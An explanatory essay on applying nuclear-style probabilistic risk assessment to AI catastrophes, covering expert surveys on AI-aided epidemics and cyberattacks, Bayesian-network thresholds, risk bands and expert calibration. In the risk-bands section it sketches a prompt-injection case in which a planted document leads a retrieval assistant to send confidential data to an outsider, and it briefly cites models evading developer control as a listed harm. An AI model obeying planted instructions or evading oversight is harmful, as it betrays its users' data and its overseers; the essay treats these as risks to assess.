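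Nuclear analysts define initiating events so that each accident sequence starts from exactly one of them, since otherwise the final sum would count some accidents twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its grid connection 0.05 times a year and that storms cause 0.02 of those losses. An analyst who lists "storm" at 0.02 and "loss of grid connection" at 0.05 gets a total of 0.07, which is 40% too high. Listing losses caused by storms at 0.02 and all other losses at 0.03 gives the correct total of 0.05.

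The AI risks are harder to separate because several of them are stages of one causal chain. Competition might lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the model's dangerous capabilities might then help an attacker build a weapon. In a PRA, competition would be a background condition that changes the probability of several later steps, not an initiating event. A direct survey could avoid most of the double counting by having each expert first estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind, then divide that figure among the catastrophe modes, with a rule for cases that fit two of them.

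### A second panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asked two groups a question close to that broad one. The groups were its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put the chance that such an event, if it happens in that period, will happen by 2031 at one in four.

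Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel put a single risk at 21.5% over a slightly shorter period, even though its death threshold was 20,000 times higher and its monetary threshold was the same. Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, and the Delphi scale also counted intangible harm and gradual losses. But the gap is large enough that anyone quoting either panel should state exactly what it was asked.

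The LEAP estimates for a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert put the probability of such a disaster by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2100, the probabilities rise to 2% and 10%.

A reader of the Delphi team's announcement, *New paper*, asked how much the panel's probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. FRI's survey partly answers his question. The median expert attributed 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. But these shares don't measure uplift, the risk that AI adds. An expert who counts every war fought with AI as an AI catastrophe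 will report a high share, even if the same wars would have broken out without AI.

Better discussion between experts could remove only part of the spread in such answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

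### A narrower question about epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids most of these problems in its work on biological risk by asking about one defined event in one year. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to WISH Pittsburgh, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities, or that certain safeguards were in place.

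The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% when participants also assumed that AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and that the law would require companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

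Most participants expected AI to reach the virology threshold after 2030. But in tests by FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. This result doesn't imply that the experts' estimate had become 1.5%, because a conditional estimate also reflects whatever else the expert imagines to be true if the condition holds. An expert who assumes such a score by early 2026 may also assume rapid progress in every other skill that an attacker needs.

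A later FRI survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) about a randomised trial before its results were known. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although an AI system had by then matched virologists on the benchmark. The definition was slightly broader, since damage of $1 trillion also counted. These were not the same 68 people, so individuals may not have been inconsistent, but the benchmark result evidently didn't move the typical estimate to 1.5%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

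Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The forecasters expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, or about five people and four people respectively. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and it tested models that are now more than a year old.

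When 65 of the forecasters heard the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also said how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs motive, materials and a way to release the virus.

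### Should analysts ask for the total or for the steps?

SaferAI, whose method Murray and colleagues describe, has built nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts, their chance of success at each step and the damage. People disagree about whether this improves on directly asking cybersecurity experts how much damage a given AI model will cause in a year.

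The case for asking directly is that experts can account for things the model omits. When an attack becomes profitable, more criminals attempt it. As losses mount, companies improve their defences and the easiest victims run out. A government might intervene if the damage became extreme. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all of this. They can also use everything known about an AI system, whereas SaferAI's experts estimate each step from the system's score on a benchmark.

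An invented example shows how much the links between factors can matter. Suppose attackers make either one or nine attempts a year, and either 2% or 18% of attempts succeed, with both values of each factor equally likely. If the two factors are independent, the average is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successful attacks a year. If high success rates attract more attempts, the average rises to 0.82. If frequent attacks lead defenders to bring the success rate down, the average falls to 0.18. Experts could give the same answers about each factor in all three cases.

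Experts may agree about every narrow step and still disagree about the total, because they reject how the organisers combined the steps. A report that shows only their agreement about the steps then makes the total look more certain than it is.

SaferAI's modellers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. If asked only for the total, each expert may imagine a different scenario, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or understood the question differently. A model with explicit steps also shows where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know before deciding what to fix. The modellers accept that assuming the factors are independent is a limitation. They could model the links between factors, but experts would then have to estimate those links too, perhaps badly.

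Older research gives the modellers some support. O'Hagan and colleagues' textbook *Uncertain Judgements* (2006) cites three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as evidence that people judge better when they work through the parts of a problem. SaferAI's modellers point out that these studies are old and may not apply to AI. One reason decomposition can help is that errors partly cancel. If five estimates are multiplied together, each is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about five. If all five errors lean the same way, the product is off by a factor of 32. Decomposition is therefore most useful when the direct guess would be very poor and the experts have no shared bias.

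Biological risk allows a rough comparison of the two methods. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimate on historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. (A web summary of the paper gives 0.1% and 0.6%.) In FRI's direct survey, the estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, but under different assumptions and for a wider class of epidemics.

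Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the bioterrorism report also gave medians close to the model's, but they had already seen its figures, which could have anchored their answers. A match between direct and decomposed estimates may also only show that both came from people with similar beliefs. SaferAI's modellers hope to run both methods on the same scenario and use the direct answers to find unrealistic parts of the model. That test would be fairer if the experts estimated the total before seeing the model.

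### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both methods as a basis for policy on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

They begin with a government's duty to justify its actions. Existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, because by the time there is firm evidence it may be too late to act. Governments still have to choose which speculations to act on, and they put little effort into some, such as alien invasion. A probability can help them choose only if good evidence supports it.

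Narayanan and Kapoor look for that evidence in past events, theory and personal judgement. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, but nobody agrees on which past events resemble the arrival of very advanced AI. There is also no theory of how AI will affect society comparable to the physical theory that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

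Taken strictly, this argument would also rule out much of reactor safety analysis. Nobody had seen a main coolant pipe rupture when the NRC asked its panel how often one would. A PRA must also cover operators misreading their instruments, which no physical theory predicts. But the pipe experts could reason from measured cracks and leaks, and trials like Active Site's can provide similar evidence for biological attacks. Experts have much less evidence about a loss of control over AI systems, so the argument is strong there.

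The essay also argues that nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting rare or unique events, because too few occur to test the forecasts. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that explicit probabilities make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. In FRI's results, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial had a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group. Their accuracy on the trial can't show that 0.18% is closer to the truth.

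Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias in their own panel. Shorter-term forecasts have erred in both directions, however. FRI's participants expected AI to match virologists years later than it did, and then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

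Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander accepts the general advice but not their confidence about restrictions. He argues that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary.

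In a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher proposes a procedure that is more or less standard PRA. Analysts start with the decision and work out how high the probability would have to be to change it. They then need to establish only whether the probability is above or below that threshold, which is often possible even with a very uncertain estimate.

In FRI's figures, for example, the two measures would cut the annual probability of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. Each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the measures would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. If both probabilities were ten times too high, they would still save at least 85. A government that thinks saving 85 lives a year justifies the cost of the measures can adopt them without settling which estimate is right.

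## How are Bayesian networks and risk bands used to set limits on AI risk?

A rough estimate can still guide a decision if it falls clearly on one side of a limit. AI companies publish limits in their safety frameworks, but hardly any include a number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, reviews the companies' limits on cyberattacks. Most describe something an AI model can do, such as giving attackers "meaningful" help, without defining "meaningful". A few are more exact. Magic, which builds AI for programming, sets its limit where a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a limit based on a twofold saving in operators' time, but later dropped it. These two figures measure savings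 in cost and time, not the probability of harm.

Companies also tend to compare a new model with AI systems that are already available, so each release can look acceptable while the total risk grows. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 20%, the total risk grows about sixfold.

### A limit as the output of a network

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to decide when an AI system has crossed a limit. They start with a limit described in words, which is crossed when AI improves attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or changes the threat rapidly or dramatically. They split this into areas such as exploit development and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), and split each area into variables. Each variable becomes a node with a few possible states and a probability for each.

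A small invented network shows the arithmetic. Two nodes, "the AI model has a dangerous capability" and "the safeguard fails", point to a third, "the attack succeeds". The probability of the capability is 0.6 and the probability that the safeguard fails is 0.2, independently of the capability. The attack's chance of success depends on both:

| Capability | Safeguard | Probability of this combination | Probability of success | Product |
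|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Fails | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Present | Holds | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Absent | Either | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The products add up to 0.068, the probability that an attack succeeds. If a test shows that the model has the capability, only the first two rows still apply, and the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

A test that finds nothing may change the estimate much less. Suppose the test detects the capability only half the time when it is present, and never gives a false alarm. A negative result then lowers the probability of the capability from 0.6 to 0.43, and the probability of success from 0.068 to 0.054. A perfect test would lower the probability of success to 0.02. This matters because most evaluations of AI models establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

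Investigators can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. If an attack has succeeded, the probability that the safeguard failed rises from 0.2 to 0.55, so they know to check the safeguard first.

Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 0.08. The system is below it before the positive test and above it afterwards. With the capability confirmed, the probability of success is 0.05 + 0.25*f*, where *f* is the probability that the safeguard fails, so the developer has to reduce *f* from 0.2 to 0.12 to comply. The method's main attraction is that it turns a disagreement about whether a model is "too dangerous" into a target for a particular safeguard.

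But 0.08 is a probability per attempt. To compare it with a yearly limit, analysts also need the number of attempts a year, which a developer can't measure from its own logs.

In the Berkeley design, the final node has states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable, and the network calculates a probability for each. Jackson and colleagues give no numerical cut-off, so a regulator would have to define the Intolerable state and decide how probable it may become before someone must act. If that probability were 5%, one regulator might halt a release and another might ask for more monitoring. Jackson and colleagues consider this a choice for society, which better statistics can't settle.

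### Where the probabilities come from

The network can take evidence from benchmarks, red-teaming (testers attacking a system to find its weaknesses), records of real attacks and experts. To combine these, analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it were data. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 20%, and the analysts count this as 10 attempts with 2 successes. A trial then records 20 successes in 40 attempts. The combined estimate is (2 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 44%. If the analysts had counted the expert's view as 100 attempts with 20 successes, the combined estimate would be (20 + 20) / (100 + 40), or about 29%.

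Jackson and colleagues suggest basing that weight on the expert's confidence. This rule is doubtful because it would give overconfident experts the most influence. In the NRC's pipe study, the analysts did nearly the opposite by widening the ranges of experts who claimed unusually little uncertainty.

The Berkeley team also prefers Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because simulation typically needs historical data. This advantage is limited, because Murray and colleagues run their simulations on ranges that experts supply, and a Bayesian network with no data needs experts just as much.

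### The phishing case study

The team's worked example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or get people to open harmful files. The final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. Some of the nodes that influence it describe the attack, such as the AI's command of language and the credibility of the message. Others describe the defence, such as email filters and how quickly defenders adapt.

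Published experiments can inform some of these nodes. Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked on a link in phishing emails from a fully automated AI system. Emails written by human experts did about as well, while only 12% of recipients clicked on a link in ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

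If the emails that get past such a filter are no more persuasive than the rest, multiplying the 2.75% that it would miss by the 54% click rate gives the share of emails that get through and are clicked, about 1.5%. If they are more persuasive and 80% of people click on them, the share is 2.2%. A network can represent this link between evading the filter and persuading the employee with arrows from the credibility of the message to both. Somebody then has to estimate how strong the link is, because neither the 2.75% nor the 54% measures it.

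Figures for the volume of phishing are harder to use. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. This fourfold increase doesn't measure uplift from AI, because it began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and criminals had other reasons to send more phishing emails. Jackson and colleagues accept that analysts need baselines from before and after the release of popular AI systems, and warn that companies selling security products may exaggerate the threat.

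The case study shows that analysts can turn a vague limit into a list of measurable variables, but not that they can estimate the probabilities reliably. The team built only small "toy" networks and reports that there is no standard way to convert an evaluation result into a probability. The network also ends at an opened email. To extend it to a catastrophe, analysts would need to add nodes for what the attacker does inside the victim's systems, how far the damage spreads and how quickly the victim recovers.

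### Large tables and missing loops

A node's parents are the nodes that point to it, and each yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in the node's table of probabilities. Ten such parents produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, more than any panel of experts will fill in carefully. Five parents with four states each produce just as many, and the Berkeley team gives some of its variables four states.

Analysts can shorten the task by assuming that each parent could cause the event by itself, independently of the others. A yes-or-no node with ten parents then needs only ten probabilities, plus one if the event can also happen without any of them. This assumption would not hold in the small network above, because the capability is much more dangerous when the safeguard has failed.

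The arrows also can't form a loop, so the network can't show that successful attacks lead companies to improve their defences, which then makes later attacks less likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a separate paper on open problems in AI risk modelling. One solution is to copy each node for every period, such as a month, so that one month's attacks can affect the next month's defences. A network of 20 nodes then becomes 240 nodes over a year, and experts have to estimate how each month affects the next.

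### Risk bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), from a group at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, asks assessors for much less precision. It puts broad coverage of hazards ahead of detailed analysis of a few, on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their method starts with a search for hazards. A reactor analyst can go through the pumps, valves and power supplies, each with its own failure rate, but a neural network has no such parts. Assessors instead go through the system's aspects, which fall into four groups:

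- Capabilities, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge, such as biochemistry.
- Affordances, meaning the access and tools that a system has, such as an internet connection.
- Impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature that it could harm.

The assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, when a system succeeds at something dangerous, and from incompetence, when it fails at something useful. They can also examine pairs of aspects, since detailed knowledge of computer security, for example, is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

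The assessors then trace the steps from an aspect to a harm. Suppose an AI assistant looks up answers in a company's document store, and an attacker plants a document there containing hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can also start from the leaked data and work backwards to what made the leak possible. Working forwards corresponds to the event trees of a nuclear PRA, and working backwards to its fault trees.

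Next, the assessors place each scenario in a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. The likelihood bands are ranges of odds over the period of the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest making these bands as wide as an order of magnitude, because a precise probability for an unprecedented event would give false confidence.

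Wide bands become a problem when an assessor has to multiply them. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the whole sequence has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. If the limit is one in 100,000, the assessment can't show whether the system complies.

A spreadsheet collects the results in a report card with combined risk estimates for the system. It also produces a matrix that counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning behind them. In 2025 the spreadsheet was still an early version in its first user tests.

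Two features make the combined estimates hard to compare with a nuclear frequency. First, Wisakanto and colleagues let their categories overlap so that assessors miss fewer hazards, but this means a scenario can be counted twice in a total. Second, when assessors disagree, they examine one another's reasons, as in a Delphi study, and then choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against underestimating a single risk, but over many risks it pushes the total above what the assessors collectively believe. In a SSHAC study, experts try to represent the centre and full range of defensible views, and leave any extra caution to the regulator. The report card is therefore more useful for finding neglected hazards than for checking a system against a numerical limit.

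### A nuclear network for software

Nuclear analysts had a similar problem when plants began to replace older controls with software. Software fails when a particular input triggers a mistake in the code, not because it wears out as a pump does, so the failure record of older equipment is little help. Testing is also slow, because engineers need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

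The closest nuclear precedent for the Berkeley design is a 2018 NRC report, *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software Failure of a Protection System* (NUREG/CR-7233). A protection system shuts a reactor down when conditions become dangerous. American and Korean researchers built a network that models each phase of such software's development, from requirements to installation. Experts judged the quality of the work in each phase and how that quality affects the number of faults developers introduce and remove. The network combines these judgements with the size of the program to estimate how many faults remain, and converts that number into a probability of failure on demand. The researchers applied it to control software at an American test reactor and to a Korean prototype protection system.

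The nuclear precedent supports using experts to link the quality of a process to a probability of failure, but it offers less support for a network about AI misuse. Reactor protection software has one narrow task, and engineers can test it against the conditions it will face. Nobody can specify in advance everything that users will ask a general-purpose AI system to do, and some users will look for requests that defeat its safeguards.

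### What the numbers would decide

Nuclear regulators use risk estimates in their decisions but do not rely on them alone. The NRC uses a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. When an owner wants to change a plant, the NRC's response under Regulatory Guide 1.174 depends on how much the change would increase the plant's core-damage frequency. The NRC does not normally consider increases of more than one in 100,000 a year. It will consider an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 if the plant's total stays below the benchmark, and its requirements for smaller increases are looser. Whatever the calculated increase, the owner must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

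This benchmark doesn't transfer easily to AI. Core damage is an intermediate event, and a containment building may still keep the radioactive material in, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. The benchmark also has a clear unit, the individual reactor. If 90 reactors were exactly at the benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about once in 110 years. For AI, a regulator would first have to decide whether a limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. Ten companies that each meet a limit of one in 10,000 a year could together create a risk of one in 1,000 a year.

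AI law has so far been more specific about the size of the harm than about its probability. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The statute sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material". Its threshold for deaths is far below the one in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, so that panel's probabilities can't be used to estimate catastrophic risk under the statute.

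Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that researchers don't agree on what it means. A developer could therefore present a Bayesian network, a set of risk bands or something less demanding, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting it.

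A safety case could also include a probability, and Jackson and colleagues see risk models as evidence for such a case. Putting numbers on its claims would make it easier to see how small doubts add up, which is easy to miss in prose. If a safety case rests on five independent claims, each 99% certain, and fails if any one is false, the chance that it fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. A failed safety case doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but a developer who claims a risk of one in 10,000 would have to show what still protects the public if one of the claims is wrong.

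### Who may set the limit?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object to how AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed the language of safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that Cold War risk analyses of nuclear systems established thresholds that society came to accept and that safety-critical and defence systems still have to meet. They argue that AI developers are replacing those thresholds with weaker ones of their own, using an arms race and speculative existential risks as justification, and that people who had no part in the decision bear the danger. Khlaaf and West want AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the established standards.

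Their argument is persuasive for AI inside such systems. Some aviation rules require a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Putting a language model in an aircraft's software doesn't make the aircraft safer, so a developer shouldn't get a looser limit by calling its product "frontier AI".

The objection is weaker for a general-purpose model that an outsider might misuse, because no established threshold covers the chance that a chatbot helps someone build a weapon. Refusing to estimate the risk would leave the decision with the developer, which is the outcome Khlaaf and West want to avoid. Jackson and colleagues accept part of the criticism, noting that companies and governments control the risk while other people are exposed to it, and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. Independent analysts can estimate how likely a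 harm is, but an elected legislature or an accountable regulator should decide how much risk people must accept.

### Comparing the frameworks

The paper on open problems grew out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. It focuses on catastrophic misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some cases of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues used the discussion and their own reading to sort the unsolved problems into five groups: model structure, model scope, evidence, validation and governance. They don't explain how they chose the participants, and they report no votes or probability estimates, so the paper is a record of informed discussion and much less formal than an elicitation.

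The Berkeley network and SaferAI's method differ mainly in purpose, since both use Bayesian networks. SaferAI starts with a particular attack and works through its steps. Its method can estimate the expected damage per year, and it shows which step limits the attacker most. The Berkeley network starts with the conditions that affect many attacks, including the defences, and estimates the probability of crossing a limit.

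The comparison's three corresponding authors had each worked on one of the two frameworks. Wisakanto is also a co-author, and the paper calls her group's method "robust and defensible". An independent team could test all three methods more convincingly by applying them to the same AI system and comparing the estimates, the expert hours required and the recommended safeguards.

The participants doubted that more detailed models would be better while the data are so poor, and largely agreed that the field will need several models. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from an attack at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but both rank three safeguards in the same order. A company can use that ranking to decide what to fix first, but a regulator with a limit of $500 million can't tell from the two models whether the company complies.

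Some participants wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. They thought no organisation should help a developer build a model and later audit it. If a regulator announces a limit in advance, the model has to be simple enough for others to repeat the calculation, which is an argument against very large networks.

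Participants also suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover just some of the ways harm could occur. If the risk from the scenarios a model covers already exceeds a limit, the system breaks that limit, since adding the missing scenarios can only increase the total. But if the model's estimate is below the limit, the regulator still doesn't know whether the system complies.

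## How can experts be tested and combined when the outcome never arrives?

If an expert estimates that AI-aided attackers have a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, analysts can't check her calibration, because that requires comparing her estimates with outcomes. Ten years without such a pandemic would fit her estimate and an estimate of 0.001% about equally well.

Pooling rare events helps less than one might expect. If an expert gives each of many unrelated events a 0.01% chance, her estimates look implausible only after about 30,000 of those events have all failed to happen. Engineers likewise need about 30,000 failure-free tests of reactor software.

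When the outcome never arrives, analysts can instead test experts on questions with known answers, on forecasts that come due within months, or on whether each expert's answers are consistent with one another. They still have to combine the experts' different answers into one.

### Test questions with known answers

The best-known scoring method is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Analysts ask each expert the questions they care about, along with test questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know but the expert doesn't. Aspinall (2005) explains the scoring in *Performance-based expert judgement*, and used it to help advise the authorities during the volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

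For each question, the expert gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value (50%) and a high value (95%). If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above. The calibration score compares these expected shares (p) with the shares that actually occur (s) over M test questions:

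I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration = 1 − F(2 × M × I)

Here F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

A second score, for information, rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Her weight is the product of the two scores, scaled so that all the experts' weights add up to one. This invented example has ten test questions:

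| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 80% |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 20% |

Expert B's ranges miss the truth four times in ten, when they should miss about once. His answers are twice as informative as the other expert's, but he still gets only a fifth of the weight. That may be unfair, since one well-calibrated expert in ten would do as badly by chance. For the volcano, Aspinall's group chose a setting called "calibration power" that makes the weights less extreme. Halving the power in this example cuts the ratio between the two calibration scores from about eight to about 2.5.

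The method has a long record in nuclear safety. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of studies that used structured expert judgement, includes seven reports on the consequences of reactor accidents from a joint project of the European Commission and the NRC. They cover subjects such as how radioactive material spreads through the air and enters food. Researchers can measure much of this on a small scale, which makes good test questions easier to find. Aspinall concedes that individual scores are harder to justify for volcanoes than in some other fields.

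Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the answer much. A 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to ask 22 experts how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the study's performance-weighted and equal-weighted medians for 2050 under strong warming were close.

### What could test an expert on AI risk?

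*SEJ applications* lists one study under information security and has no category for AI, though the list stops in August 2022, before most of the AI studies began. SaferAI gives its experts equal weight, and the Delphi study of 24 risks reports plain averages. The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to performance weighting by reporting a separate figure for the 15 people who best predicted its laboratory trial, which in effect gives the other forecasters no weight.

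Analysts could test experts by asking them to predict the result of an uplift trial before it is published, a new AI system's score on a benchmark, or the number of companies that ransomware gangs will list as victims next quarter. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of uplift trials with a risk model's estimates before adding those results to the model. The same comparison could be used to score the experts who supplied the estimates. Platforms such as ForecastBench already compare human and AI forecasters, but they haven't yet focused on technical questions like these.

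It is much less clear that skill on such questions carries over to estimating catastrophes, because each question tests only one step in a long chain. A virologist may know how often novices ruin a cell culture but have no idea how many groups want to release a virus. With a decomposed model, analysts could therefore give each expert a different weight for each step. But they would still struggle to test experts on the number of serious attempts, because there are few known cases from which to write questions.

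Testing experts on short-range forecasts also favours those who expect next quarter to look like the last one. This expectation is usually correct, but it fails in a quarter when a catastrophe happens.

Researchers can partly check the weights by calculating them from half of the test questions and seeing whether they improve the panel's answers to the other half. There is no reason to use the weights on harder questions if they fail this check. Passing it shows that experts' skill carries over between ordinary questions, but applying the weights to unprecedented events still assumes that it carries over to those too.

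### Do an expert's answers fit together?

Some errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on smaller companies. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because he had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability.

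The team also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. A low correlation is a reasonable warning sign, but it would be a poor basis for weighting experts, because it would penalise a lone expert who is confident and right. Murray and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't measure accuracy, and that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

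Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed similar checks on whole models. If a large change in one input barely affects the total, an error in that input matters less. This check gives little reassurance about a model like SaferAI's, which multiplies its main factors, because doubling any one of them doubles the total. Consistent estimates can also be inaccurate, since an expert who overestimates every frequency tenfold can still rank them correctly and get every ratio between them right.

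### Averages that differ 34-fold

Suppose three experts put the yearly frequency of a catastrophe at 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ (one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million). The arithmetic mean is

(0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) / 3 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³

The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000. The two averages differ by a factor of 34. A regulator with a limit of one in 1,000 a year would accept the system under the geometric mean and reject it under the other average.

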